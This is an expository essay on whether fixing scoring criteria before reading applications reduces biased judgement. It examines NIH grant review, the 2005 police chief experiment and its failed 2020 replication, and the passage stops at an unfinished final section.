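# Committing to Scoring Criteria Before Reading Applications: Does It Reduce Biased Judgement?

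## How fixing the criteria first could reduce bias

People who judge applications are often advised to decide what they are looking for, and how much each quality matters, before they open the first one. UMD ADVANCE's *Constructing Clear Evaluation Criteria and Using a Rubric* (2024), a brief for search committees at the University of Maryland, is a typical example. It advises committees to agree on four to eight main criteria before evaluation begins, write down what evidence would count for each, and apply the same form to every candidate. The brief recommends this because committee members with only a loose standard may unconsciously favour people like themselves.

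Fixing the criteria first is meant to prevent shifting criteria, which means changing what counts as merit after seeing an applicant, in a way that suits a favoured person or group. Suppose a member of a hiring panel likes an applicant for reasons unrelated to the work. The applicant has long experience but little education, and the panel member sincerely concludes that experience is what the job needs. If the favourite had held the better degree, the panel member would have decided that education was essential. This is hard to detect because each decision has a respectable reason. A panel that has already written down how much experience and education count cannot shift its criteria so easily, or at least has to notice that it is doing so. The police chief experiment of 2005 turned this idea into standard advice.

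### Terms

A criterion is a quality that evaluators score applicants on, such as experience. A rubric is a written list of criteria with a scale for each, often with descriptions of what earns each score. A weight is how much a criterion counts towards the final judgement. Prior commitment means stating the criteria or their weights before seeing the applicant.

None of this settles how the separate scores become a decision. An evaluator may look over the scores and give an overall rating, a single judgement that nobody calculates from them. The alternative is scoring by rule, where a formula fixed in advance produces the result. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, set out the usual formula, a weighted sum:

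total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The rule covers only the combining. An interviewer's subjective impression can still go in, provided that the interviewer turns it into a number first.

Bias here means a systematic difference in how evaluators judge equally qualified people from different groups. Noise is error that favours no group, such as when one reader marks harder than another, or the same reader marks harder when tired. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, uses both words more broadly, with bias meaning the average error and noise the variability of error. By his definition, an evaluator who scores everybody a point too high is biased, even if no group is disadvantaged. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on the same ideas in radiation oncology, gives the relation as mean squared error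 = bias² + noise². A procedure can therefore make judgements much more accurate by reducing noise while leaving bias unchanged.

Noise, as well as bias, can widen the gap in how groups are treated. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, asked people to accept or reject applicants to a fictional honour society. They measured noise by how poorly people told stronger applicants from weaker ones. They measured bias by the difference in acceptance threshold (the level of qualification an evaluator requires to accept someone) between more and less attractive applicants. If an evaluator makes 20 mistakes, 12 in favour of attractive applicants and 8 in favour of the others, attractive applicants benefit from 4 more mistakes. Halving the mistakes in the same proportion gives 6 and 4, which reduces the difference to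 2. Keeping all 20 but splitting them 11 and 9 also reduces it to 2. So a rubric might narrow the gap just by making people more careful, regardless of when they received it.

### Four points where bias can enter

Bias can enter through the choice of criteria, their weights, the scores on each criterion, and the final verdict. Grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, is a useful case because all four are visible. From 2009 to January 2025, the NIH asked its assigned reviewers, usually three, to score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst) on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. The reviewers then gave an overall score, weighing the five criteria as they saw fit.

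A criterion can favour one group even if it is fixed before anyone reads an application. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) point out in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* that the NIH's "investigators" and "environment" criteria explicitly directed reviewers to consider who the applicants were and where they worked. Reputation and institutional prestige, which tend to favour white applicants, can influence both judgements. In January 2025 the NIH merged the two criteria into one yes-or-no question about whether the team and its resources have gaps, partly to limit the influence of reputation. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals for panel*, simulated a change of this kind on scores from 2014–2016 and concluded that it was unlikely to change the Black–white gap in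 rates of reaching panel discussion by much.

The weights given to the criteria can decide which applicant ranks first. For example, applicant A scores 8 for experience and 4 for education, while applicant B scores 4 and 8. With a weight of 0.6 on experience and 0.4 on education, A gets 6.4 and B gets 5.6. Swapping the weights reverses these totals without changing any of the individual scores. Either pair of weights would be easy to defend, so an evaluator who prefers A can make A win by deciding, after reading both files, that experience matters more.

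Changing the weights can also reorder candidates whose strengths are less lopsided. Meijer and colleagues score five hypothetical candidates for a management post on four measures. Under equal weights, candidate 4 beats candidate 2 by 13.5 to 13. When the ability test and the interview count double, candidate 2 leads candidate 4 by 20.5 to 19.5. Candidate 5 ranks first under both weightings, and Meijer and colleagues note that in practice expert weights and equal weights tend to give very similar results. Changing the weights should matter most when the leading candidates have close scores and different strengths.

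Bias can still enter through the scores when the weights are fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator commits to 0.4 for experience and 0.6 for education, the weights under which B won. If the evaluator likes A and adds one point to each of A's scores, making them 9 for experience and 5 for education, A wins by 6.6 to 6.4, even though the evaluator kept to the agreed weights.

Something like this may be happening at the NIH, though the evidence is observational. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, suspected that reviewers combined the five criteria differently for Black and white applicants, which would be bias in the weights. They compared applications from Black and white scientists matched on career stage, field, type of degree and other features. The Black applicants' overall scores were 0.466 points worse on the nine-point scale, or 0.350 after further adjustments.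 They argue that 0.3 points is enough to matter near the funding line. The difference fell to about 0.01 after adjusting for the five criterion scores, so almost the whole gap was already present in those scores. Reviewers did count the "approach" score slightly more heavily against Black applicants, but differences in weighting rarely moved an overall score by as much as 0.1.

Fixed weights would have removed very little of this gap, which is a problem for anyone who expects prior commitment to remove most of the bias. The reviewers' scores may not have been biased, since Erosheva and colleagues list other possible explanations, including research topics, publication records and unequal mentoring earlier in a career. We also can't tell from the data whether reviewers scored the criteria before forming an overall opinion, because a reviewer who settled on an opinion first and then chose five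 scores to match would leave much the same pattern. "Approach" is also a broad heading, so reviewers can change what it means from one application to the next. Descriptions of what earns each score are supposed to limit that, but a bare list of criteria doesn't include them.

People can also set the scores aside when making the final decision. Meijer and colleagues describe a procedure in which the decision-maker sees the calculated total and may then adjust it. In their example, the decision-maker adds two points to candidate 1 for a useful skill that nobody had assessed, which raises the candidate's equally weighted total from 15 to 17, level with the best candidate in the set. Meijer and colleagues expect people to like this procedure better than a strict rule, but to judge less accurately with it.

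At the NIH, panels used the preliminary overall scores to nominate roughly half of the applications for no discussion. Prakash and colleagues explain that the panel then went through these again, and that a single reviewer's objection was enough to bring one back. There may be good reasons for this safeguard, but it can also give a favourite a second chance. Reviewers also do not always update their criterion scores when they change their verdict. Erosheva and colleagues found that, among assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion, only 43% recorded a change in their criterion scores.

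Committing to criteria first directly blocks only one of these routes, which is changing the criteria or weights after seeing an applicant. It doesn't correct criteria or weights that were slanted from the start, and evaluators can still score an applicant generously or overrule the total. It might help indirectly, for instance if people who have declared a standard feel bound to score honestly by it, but that is a guess about psychology and needs its own evidence.

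### Four practices under one name

Advice about "setting criteria first" runs together at least four practices, which differ in who does the choosing and in what binds the result.

| Practice | Who picks the criteria | Who sets the weights | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the importance of listed qualities | Someone else | The evaluator, roughly | Usually an overall rating |
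| Writing one's own criteria | The evaluator | The evaluator, if anyone | Usually an overall rating |
| Receiving a supplied rubric | Someone else | Someone else or the evaluator | An overall rating or a total |
| Scoring by rule | Either | Whoever writes the formula | The formula |

Rating the importance of listed qualities is the weakest commitment of the four. An evaluator who marks education as "very important" has stated a priority, publicly or privately, but may still hire the less educated applicant without breaking any rule. Writing one's own criteria takes more thought, but the evaluator may write a vague standard or one that describes their own career. Roy and colleagues treat self-written and supplied criteria as separate categories, which is sensible because a supplied rubric also gives evaluators information about what matters. That information can make them more accurate, and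 it might help just as much if they received it halfway through the applications.

Scoring by rule is the strictest practice and has the best record for accuracy. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies that compared formulas with overall judgement. Formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even when the people judging knew the job and the organisation well. This result measures how accurately selectors predict performance, not whether they treat groups equally, though advocates of rubrics sometimes cite it. A formula always combines the same scores in the same way, which removes inconsistency from that step, but any bias in the scores carries through to the result.

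Blind hiring, such as hiding applicants' names, is a different remedy. *Pre-Analysis Plan for “The Effects and Dynamics of Blind Hiring”* (Kim, Kim and Sung, 2025) defines it as concealing observable group characteristics such as gender and race. Committing to criteria first leaves those characteristics visible but limits how evaluators can change the standard, which blind hiring does not do. An organisation can use both.

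Hiding applicants' identities doesn't always work, because reviewers can sometimes guess who they are. Nakamura and colleagues had contract staff remove names, institutions and other clues from 1,200 real NIH applications, which took 2 to 8 hours each plus checking. Reviewers still correctly named the scientist or research group in about a fifth of their reviews of the edited applications. Committing to criteria first does not depend on hiding identity, so correct guesses do not weaken it.

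### What a fair test needs

Testing whether early commitment to criteria reduces bias requires a comparison group that shows measurable bias without it. If that group already treats men and women alike, finding "no difference" among evaluators who committed early is no evidence that commitment works. Roy and colleagues had a suitable comparison group. Their applicants' grades, interview scores and recommendation letters added up to either 13 or 14 points on a common scale, and each application was randomly paired with a face that was equally likely to be attractive or less attractive. People without any intervention set a lower acceptance threshold for the attractive faces. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations among volunteers and 0.29 among paid participants, which is small but clear with about 400 people in each group. Because the pairing was random, the difference could not come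 from the applicants' merits. The NIH comparison relied on matching, which cannot rule out differences in merit in the same way, however carefully it is done.

The researchers also have to assign the timing at random, because committees that choose to fix their criteria early may already care more about fairness than other committees and might have behaved better anyway. The two groups should also differ only in timing. In the cleanest design, everyone states weights for the same criteria, half of them before seeing the applicants and half after. If one half gets a rubric in advance and the other half gets nothing, any benefit could come from the rubric itself rather than from the timing. Testing a formula likewise requires a comparison group that has the same rubric and timing but gives an overall rating instead.

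A test of whether a procedure reduces bias also has to compare the gap between groups with and without that procedure. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, white scientists scored 0.23 points better than matched Black scientists on the original applications, a statistically significant difference. With identities removed, the difference was 0.12 and no longer significant. That loss of significance doesn't show that the gap itself changed. The planned test of that change was inconclusive (p = 0.17), although a secondary comparison with randomly chosen white applicants did reach significance. The gap narrowed almost entirely because white scientists' scores got worse, while Black scientists' scores hardly changed.

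Detecting a change in a gap takes far more data than detecting the gap itself. Even with 400 applications in each group, Nakamura and colleagues calculated only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the change they observed was about half that size. A small experiment on fixing criteria first can easily miss a real benefit, and when it does report one, it is likely to overestimate its size.

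## The police chief experiment of 2005

The standard evidence for committing to criteria early comes from *Constructed Criteria*, a 2005 paper by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen. It reports three small experiments, and only the last tests prior commitment. Other psychologists had already shown that evaluators change what they count as merit when it suits them. Uhlmann and Cohen wanted to know whether this change helps to cause discrimination or only provides an excuse for it. If it is only an excuse, fixing the criteria early would remove the excuse without changing the decision.

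### Evaluators who changed what mattered

In 2002 the psychologists Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner published *Processes in Racial Discrimination*, which describes an experiment on college admissions. They measured students' racial prejudice with a questionnaire and asked them to judge Black and white applicants to their university. The applicants' test scores and high-school achievement were both strong, both weak, or mixed, with one strong and the other weak.

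Race made little difference when an applicant's credentials were all strong or all weak. When they were mixed, the more prejudiced students judged Black applicants less favourably than white ones. They also gave the most importance to whichever measure the Black applicant had done badly on, test scores or school achievement. Either ranking is reasonable, so researchers could not detect the bias from one student's answers, only by comparing students who saw the same credentials attached to different races.

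Psychologists explain this pattern with a theory called aversive racism. *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the people the theory applies to as torn between their stereotypes and a wish to comply with a norm against discrimination. They are often unaware of their own bias and try not to appear biased, so they tend to discriminate only when they can find another plausible reason for the decision, as they can when an applicant has mixed credentials.

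Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, studied the same behaviour in hiring and college admissions. They use "casuistry" to mean citing acceptable criteria to justify a choice that is actually based on a person's social group. In one of their six studies, participants chose a candidate for a stereotypically male job in construction. Two résumés stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience, and the researchers randomly varied which belonged to a man and which to a woman.

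When the résumés gave no sign of gender, about three-quarters of participants chose the candidate with more education. About the same share did so when that candidate was a man, but only a little over 40% did when that candidate was a woman. Payne and Cameron (2015) recount in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals* that participants generally justified their choice by education, but cited experience when the woman had more education.

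The version without gender is the most useful part of this study for judging prior commitment, because it suggests which standard these evaluators would have chosen if they had not known whom it would help. Most preferred education. If they had all been held to that preference, the better-educated woman would have won about as often as the better-educated man.

Evaluators may not notice that they are doing this. Payne and Cameron report that in later studies in the series, people who had made a decision through casuistry were worse at remembering the criteria behind it. If so, asking committee members afterwards what criteria they had been using won't reliably show whether they changed them, even when they answer honestly.

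The direction of the bias depends on the setting. In the admissions studies, participants chose between a Black and a white applicant with different strengths, and they favoured the Black applicant whichever strengths that applicant had. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found the same preference, and participants again used non-racial information to explain their choice. Participants' level of prejudice predicted both which applicant they chose and how they justified it. So people shift criteria to favour a group they want to help as well as to disadvantage one they dislike, and a committee that wants more diversity can do this too.

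The second study in the 2006 paper showed that people formed justifications while evaluating the candidates, not only afterwards for an audience. Criteria set before the reading starts could therefore change the choice itself. If people looked for reasons only after choosing, a panel with fixed criteria would find its choice harder to explain but might still make it.

None of these studies tested whether ranking the criteria earlier would reduce bias. In their summary of the six studies from 2004, Norton and colleagues say that they varied the setting (employment or college admissions), the social category (gender or race) and the motive (favouring one's own group or another one), but they don't list the timing of the ranking. Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner varied race and credentials. Both papers are good evidence that evaluators shift criteria, but they provide little evidence about what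 happens to bias when evaluators are prevented from doing so.

### Experiments 1 and 2: the same credentials, valued differently

Uhlmann and Cohen showed the shift more cleanly in Experiment 1. Each of 73 students evaluated one applicant for the job of police chief and rated how important various qualities were for the job. The applicant was either streetwise or educated. The streetwise applicant was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods but had little formal education. The educated applicant had schooling and administrative experience but was less streetwise. Each profile described a man for some participants and a woman for others.

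Participants rated education at 8.27 for importance when the male applicant had it, and at 7.07 when he didn't. They did not rate education as more important when the female applicant had it. They even rated being family-oriented and having children, which people tend to associate with women, as more important in a police chief when the male applicant had a family.

The applicant's qualifications did not influence participants' views of the job equally for male and female candidates, so learning about the job from the applicant doesn't explain the result. Somebody who knows little about police chiefs might reasonably infer from a highly educated candidate that the post calls for education, but they would have the same reason to infer this when the candidate is a woman.

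Uhlmann and Cohen also checked a second objection, that participants might have seen the same file differently depending on the applicant's gender, for instance by taking the man's degree more seriously. They found that participants did not see the male and female applicants as having different strengths and weaknesses. Gender instead affected how much importance participants gave to those qualities, so bias entered through the weights rather than the scores. Erosheva and colleagues found the reverse in NIH grant review.

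How much each file leaves open to interpretation may explain the difference between the two settings. When a short description calls an applicant well educated, a biased evaluator can't easily dispute it and has to change the weight given to each criterion instead. A 12-page research plan (the usual length for a major NIH grant) gives the evaluator plenty of room to dispute whether the approach is sound. This is a guess, but if it's right, experiments with short summaries will tend to make shifting weights seem more important, and remedies that target the weights seem more effective, than they are for long files.

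Each participant in Experiment 1 gave only one set of ratings, after seeing one applicant, so the experiment did not observe anyone changing their view of education. Uhlmann and Cohen inferred the shift by comparing group averages. Because participants were randomly assigned an applicant, this inference is sound for the groups, but it can't identify which individuals shifted, or whether many people shifted a little or a few people a lot.

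Experiment 2 reversed the stereotype by asking 112 students to evaluate an applicant for a post in women's studies. They rated credentials as more important when the female applicant had them, but did not do the same for the male applicant. Female participants accounted for most of this effect. The result makes it hard to argue that people simply attach more value to anything a man has done. They seem to associate the job with one sex and adjust the criteria to favour applicants of that sex.

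Neither experiment could show whether people liked the male applicant first and then decided that his qualities were important, or rated his qualities as important for some other reason and liked him as a result. The two judgements may also have been unrelated. To find out, Uhlmann and Cohen had to manipulate the criteria and see whether the evaluations changed.

### Experiment 3: committing before knowing the applicant's gender

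For Experiment 3 they left the university and recruited 117 visitors to a beach and a town fair. The job was again police chief. One group rated the importance of the listed qualities before learning the applicant's gender. The others made no such commitment and learned about the applicant first. Everyone then gave an overall rating of the applicant. The result came from the male participants, whose average ratings were these:

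| Applicant | No commitment | Commitment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.06 | 5.07 | −0.99 |
| Woman | 4.53 | 5.31 | +0.78 |
| Man's lead | 1.53 | −0.24 | −1.77 |

Men who had not committed to scoring criteria beforehand rated the male applicant a point and a half higher than a woman with the same file. When men committed to criteria first, they rated the woman slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

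The man's lower rating accounts for 0.99 points (56%) of the 1.77-point change in the gap, and the woman's higher rating for the other 44%. The average over both applicants fell only slightly, from about 5.30 to 5.19, so commitment did not make the men harsher or more generous in general. When Nakamura and colleagues hid the identities of grant applicants, by contrast, almost all of the change was in one group's scores.

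The experiment can't show that the male participants overrated the male applicant by about a point and underrated the female one by about three-quarters of a point, because nobody rated the same file without being told the applicant's gender. The ratings under commitment aren't a neutral standard either, since those participants also knew the applicant's gender when they gave their overall rating.

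If the result is real, the effect is large for such a small intervention. Participants only rated the importance of listed qualities, the weakest of the four practices in the previous section, and nobody held them to their ratings. A man who had rated street experience as essential could still have given a streetwise woman a poor overall rating, or decided on reading her file that her experience wasn't quite the right kind, but apparently the men, on average, did neither.

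That could mean people feel more bound by a declared standard than one would expect. It should also raise some suspicion, because such a small intervention rarely removes a bias entirely.

### How much 117 people can show

The key statistical result was a three-way interaction (p = .04), which tests whether commitment changed the gap between the male and female applicants differently for male and female evaluators. It can therefore be significant partly because of the female evaluators, for example if their gap happened to move in the opposite direction from the men's. A hiring committee would want to know whether committing first reduces bias, which a two-way interaction between commitment and applicant gender would test more directly.

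The experiment had three factors with two levels each, which divided the 117 participants into eight groups. If the groups were equal in size, each had 14 or 15 people, so each of the four averages in the table is based on about 15 men. Two or three men with strong opinions about female police officers could noticeably change such an average.

A design with 15 people in each of four groups can reliably detect only a change that is very large for a study of bias. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the change in the gap is √(4/15), or about 0.52 standard deviations of the ratings. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true change must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or nearly 1.5 standard deviations. If the men at the beach and the fair had started with a bias no larger than the preference for attractive applicants that Roy and colleagues measured, and commitment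 had removed all of it, a comparison with 15 men per group would have detected the improvement less than 10% of the time. Detecting the complete removal of a 0.3 standard deviation bias with 80% power would take about 350 men per group, or 1,400 in all.

The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table. Because the p-value was .04, an identical experiment with new participants would reach p < .05 only about 54% of the time, even if the true effect were as large as the observed one.

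In Experiment 2 the favouritism came mainly from women, and in Experiment 3 it came from men. A plausible explanation for both results is that people defend jobs they associate with their own sex. But a researcher could also arrive at this explanation after seeing the data, and could have found a different one if men had been fair and women biased in the police chief experiment. In 2005 psychologists rarely registered their hypotheses in advance, so a reader can't easily tell how firmly Uhlmann and Cohen expected this pattern. Testing for an effect in men and women separately also raises the probability of at least one false positive from 5% to nearly 10%.

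An effect confined to men would also be less useful, because the average improvement on a panel with equal numbers of men and women would be about half the figure in the table.

All participants in Experiment 3 saw the same type of applicant, whereas Experiment 1 used two types. This design needed fewer participants, but it limits the conclusion. *Constructed Criteria* argues that evaluators adapt their criteria to whatever profile the favoured applicant has, streetwise or educated. A convincing test would show that commitment prevents this for both profiles. With only one profile, commitment might have helped only because of something particular to that description. For example, the description might have included a quality that men found easy to discount in a woman until they had said how much it mattered.

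Visitors to a beach and a fair vary more in age and occupation than psychology students do, so the result doesn't depend on the habits of undergraduates. But they weren't appointing a real police chief, didn't have to persuade colleagues and weren't comparing one application with many others.

### What else could have closed the gap

Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation is that commitment stopped the men from rationalising their choice by redefining the job around the male applicant. Even if the result is real, the two groups also differed in other ways, any of which might have caused it.

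The list of qualities may have helped simply by making people read the description more carefully. If so, showing people the list would be enough, without asking them to rate it. An experiment could test this by giving a third group the same list in advance to read but not rate.

*Reducing Physical Attractiveness Bias*, a paper on hiring decisions, describes a comparison of this kind, although it deals with looks and not gender. In one of its two experiments, participants either rated themselves on statements about wanting to respond without prejudice or merely read them before evaluating job applicants. Those who merely read the statements still favoured attractive applicants. In the other experiment, warning people about the bias didn't remove it either. Reminders alone therefore seem to do little, which is slight evidence against the idea that the men in the police chief experiment just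 needed prompting. But the statements concerned a person's own fairness. Nobody in the experiment that used them committed to job criteria, and reading a list of job criteria gives people information that a reminder to be fair does not.

The comparison also suggests that a commitment could work through its content or through the act of committing. People like to be consistent with what they have said. A man who has just rated the criteria carefully may see himself as a careful and impartial judge and act accordingly, even if he has forgotten how he rated education. In that case, committing to almost any fair-minded statement might help, even one without criteria.

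There is some evidence that people keep to criteria they have already used, though some do so more than others. Norton, Vandello and colleagues (2007), in *Colorblindness and Diversity*, found that white participants were more likely than others to apply the same criteria to later decisions. In a second study, white participants who made several selections between candidates of different races tended to choose diverse sets, regardless of the candidates' specific qualifications, to appear colour-blind. Someone choosing only one person cannot choose a diverse set, and has to use the criteria to justify the choice. The visitors in Experiment 3 judged a single applicant, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a committee would draw up a shortlist.

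*The Policy-People Gap* finds that decision-makers choose policies that would select different applicants from the ones they select case by case. Committing to criteria asks people to think about policy, so it could change their decisions even where there is no bias to remove. This seems unlikely to explain the police chief result. If thinking in the abstract had made participants value the applicant's profile more or less, the man's and the woman's ratings should have moved in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions.

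It is harder to rule out that some participants in the commitment group guessed the researchers were interested in sexism and made sure not to show any. Participants in this group filled in ratings for a stereotypically male job before seeing an applicant, and then learned that the applicant was a woman. The slight lead for the woman under commitment would fit this explanation, but it would fit equal treatment just as well.

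If the men's overall ratings followed the criteria they had declared, as they should if the commitment binds, that would favour Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation over most of these alternatives. Men who had called the applicant's particular strengths essential should rate both the man and the woman highly, and men who had called them unimportant should rate both low. If the gap closed but the overall ratings bore no relation to the declared criteria, something other than a fixed standard must have closed it. With 15 men per group, though, such a correlation would be too imprecise to settle much.

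### How much bias needs an excuse

All of these studies concern bias concealed by a respectable reason. How much prior commitment can help depends on what share of the total bias is of this kind. Barron and colleagues designed a hiring experiment that allows a rough estimate of that share.

Barron and colleagues first had 80 people take a set of quizzes and serve as job candidates. Another 240 people acted as employers, each making nine choices between two candidates. They earned a payment when they hired the one who had done better on a logic task. The employers saw each candidate's gender and whether the candidate held a certificate in general knowledge or in word search, awarded to the top 30% on each quiz. After each choice, employers could sell that choice for €0.10 and let chance decide, which let the researchers identify people who didn't really care which candidate they got.

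When a man and a woman had identical qualifications, employers chose the man 57% of the time, a preference the certificates could not explain. When each candidate held a different certificate, employers chose the man about 58% of the time, although those who preferred him could now say that his certificate was more relevant. If people mostly discriminate when they have an excuse, the second figure should have been much higher. When only one candidate had a certificate, employers chose that candidate 75 to 85% of the time, with no significant difference between men and women.

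Some employers behaved much as the theory of aversive racism predicts, though the averages don't show it. When the qualifications were equal, about 13% of employers openly favoured women and about 26% openly favoured men. But when the certificates differed, the employers who had openly favoured women chose men more often, to a similar degree as those who had favoured men all along. Barron and colleagues estimate that between 4 and 8% of all employers discriminated against women only when differing certificates gave them an excuse. They also checked that careless choices, or attempts to hire equal numbers of men and women, would not produce the same pattern.

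The behaviour that prior commitment is supposed to prevent did occur in this experiment, but it was a fairly small part of the problem. If each employer had declared in advance which certificate mattered more, this would have constrained choices between differently qualified candidates, including choices by employers who discriminated openly. It would not have affected choices between equally qualified candidates, where the bias was just as large. Employers would also have needed a rule for ties, such as a coin toss.

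The 4 to 8% figure may not apply to real hiring. Two certificates give employers fewer excuses for favouring men than a full application does. Employers who had a financial reason to choose well may also have acted more openly on a belief that men are better at logic, which was false for these candidates, as the women had done no worse. In a field where people would be ashamed to be seen favouring men, more of the bias might be disguised, and fixing the criteria early could then prevent more of it.

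### Feeling objective

Uhlmann and Cohen also asked participants how objective they felt they had been. Those who felt more objective tended to favour the male applicant more.

This fits their account rather well. Someone who has redefined the job around a favourite makes a decision that follows from the stated criteria, so it feels objective. But the finding is a correlation and could have other explanations. People who think highly of their own judgement may trust their first impressions, which for a job like police chief may favour a man. Or people who see nothing wrong with preferring a man for the job may sincerely report that they were objective.

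Whichever of these is right, an evaluator's confidence in having been fair is not evidence of fairness, and if anything is slight evidence of bias. This matters when interpreting later studies of rubrics and hiring procedures, because researchers often ask the people involved whether the new procedure made them more objective. A procedure could make evaluators feel more objective without making them less biased. In principle, it might even make things worse by giving them more confidence in a judgement they would otherwise have questioned.

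### From a town fair to search committees

Search committees that follow advice based on Experiment 3, such as UMD ADVANCE's brief, have to do much more than the experiment's participants did. The visitors to the beach and the fair each worked alone, rated a list of criteria that somebody else had drawn up, and judged one person. Writing criteria down and agreeing on them with colleagues could well strengthen the commitment, but Uhlmann and Cohen didn't test that.

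Their paper nevertheless became part of the case for changing how universities hire. In April 2012, *Empirically-Based Search Practices* (Albiston, 2012), a set of slides for a University of California meeting on faculty searches, presented it directly after Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse's well-known study of blind auditions in orchestras. The pairing was uneven because Goldin and Rouse had used the records of real auditions, while the experiment on commitment had 117 participants and no actual job.

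When Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias, the only study they knew of that showed this was *Constructed Criteria*. A replication published in 2020 had already failed to reproduce its result.

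## The 2020 replication and the missing bias

The 2020 replication repeated the situation in which men had favoured the male applicant for police chief, but this time men did not favour him. It left out the step of committing to criteria, which had apparently reduced the bias in 2005 and is the part of the research that matters most to hiring committees.

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, in *Creative destruction in science*, combined material from Experiment 1 of 2005 with material from a later paper by Uhlmann and Cohen, *“I Think It, Therefore It’s True”* (2007). They tested 3,251 people in the United States, compared with 73 in the original Experiment 1, and registered their main analyses in advance. Uhlmann was on the team, so it is very unlikely that they set out to discredit the original work.

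The finding that people who felt more objective had favoured the male applicant more was only a correlation. In their 2007 paper, Uhlmann and Cohen followed it up by making some participants feel objective before they judged an applicant. Those participants relied more on their sexist beliefs, and on stereotypes that the researchers had just brought to mind. Uhlmann and Cohen proposed that people who see themselves as rational assume that whatever they think must be true, and act on it.

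### What the participants did

A survey firm recruited the participants online. They first unscrambled sentences, which for half of them included words such as "pink", "Barbie" and "make-up", to bring gender stereotypes to mind. Each participant then did one of four short tasks. Some rated their agreement with statements like "My decisions are rational and objective", and others did the same for neutral statements about sleep or the radio. The rest wrote about a time they had lived up to their most important value, or a time they had failed to.

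The essays were meant to test whether the bias was motivated. If people favour men to protect their self-image, a reminder of failure should make the bias worse and a reminder of success should reduce it.

Participants then imagined that they were the newly elected mayor of a town with a corrupt police department and had to appoint a police chief. Each read about one applicant, called either Brian or Karen Rosno, who was either streetwise or educated. Brian's and Karen's descriptions were otherwise the same. Participants rated the applicant's qualities, then rated how important those qualities were for a police chief, and finally judged whether the applicant should get the job.

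### The results

Tierney and colleagues had planned to analyse the data twice, once with everybody and once after excluding unreliable answers. They excluded people who failed an attention check, rushed, misremembered the applicant's gender or said that the gender had influenced them. The table gives the gap between Brian's and Karen's hiring ratings in standard deviations. The two gaps after exclusions are calculated from the published test statistics.

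| Evaluators | Number (approx.) | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full sample | 921 | 0.13 in Karen's favour | .052 |
| Men, after exclusions | 508 | 0.15 in Karen's favour | .096 |
| Women, full sample | 2,288 | 0.02 in Brian's favour | .661 |
| Women, after exclusions | 1,636 | 0.10 in Brian's favour | .047 |

Tierney and colleagues call the men's preference for Karen favouritism in their main text, but the evidence for it is weaker than that word suggests. Neither p-value is below .05, and in the full sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of a standard deviation in Karen's favour to almost exactly zero, so the men may have had no preference. But the interval practically rules out an average preference for Brian, which the 2005 experiments would lead one to expect.

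The women's small preference for Brian appeared only after the exclusions, and Tierney and colleagues warn that it depends on the method of analysis. Neither result is reliable enough to support a new theory about which sex discriminates.

These averages also pool people who did different puzzles and tasks beforehand. Only about 115 men, one in eight, would have had the neutral version of both, which is the closest match to the 2005 conditions. An estimate from 115 men would be uncertain by nearly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The full sample shows that men aren't generally biased in this way when they judge these applications, but it can't give a precise estimate for men who haven't done a puzzle first.

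The 2020 replication also did not find the shift in criteria. In 2005, participants rated education as more important when the male applicant had it. In 2020, the applicant's gender had no overall effect on how important participants thought the qualities were or how strong they thought the applicant was in each.

The one exception was people who considered themselves objective, who did adjust the criteria, but in Karen's favour. The planned measure was a correlation, for each participant, between how strong the applicant was on each quality and how important the participant considered that quality. A high correlation in one person doesn't prove bias, since the applicant may really have what the job needs. But if correlations are higher among people who read about Karen than among people who read the same description of Brian, then people are adjusting the criteria to suit the woman.

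The task that made people feel objective also led men to rate Karen more favourably. In 2007, the same kind of task had made people rely more on stereotypes against women.

| | 2005 and 2007 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's hiring ratings | Favoured the man | Leaned towards the woman, or neutral |
| Importance of criteria | Shifted towards the man's strengths | No overall shift |
| People who felt objective | Favoured the man | Shifted criteria towards the woman |
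| Making people feel objective | More reliance on stereotypes | Men rated the woman higher |
| Committing to criteria first | Removed the men's bias | Not tested |

The third and fourth rows show that feeling objective went with favouring men in the earlier studies and with favouring women in 2020, so it doesn't reliably indicate which group an evaluator favours. Perhaps feeling objective encourages people to act on whatever view they already hold, as the 2007 paper proposed, and the prevailing view has changed.

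### What experts expected

Before the results were known, Tierney and colleagues asked 194 researchers to predict them. 184 of them predicted that men would discriminate against the female applicant. Their average forecast was a gap of 0.36 standard deviations in Brian's favour among male evaluators, and 0.11 among female evaluators. The actual gap among men was in the female applicant's favour, nearly half a standard deviation away from the forecast.

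Across the 24 effects the forecasters considered, their individual forecasts had a small but statistically significant association with the results. Their own beliefs about gender didn't affect their accuracy, so strong views on sexism alone don't explain why they expected bias. They may have relied on the published literature, which included the 2005 and 2007 papers.

Anyone who writes advice for search committees should be worried that 95% of the forecasters expected a bias that did not appear. These forecasters were the kind of people a university might ask how to make hiring fairer.

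### What this does to the case for prior commitment

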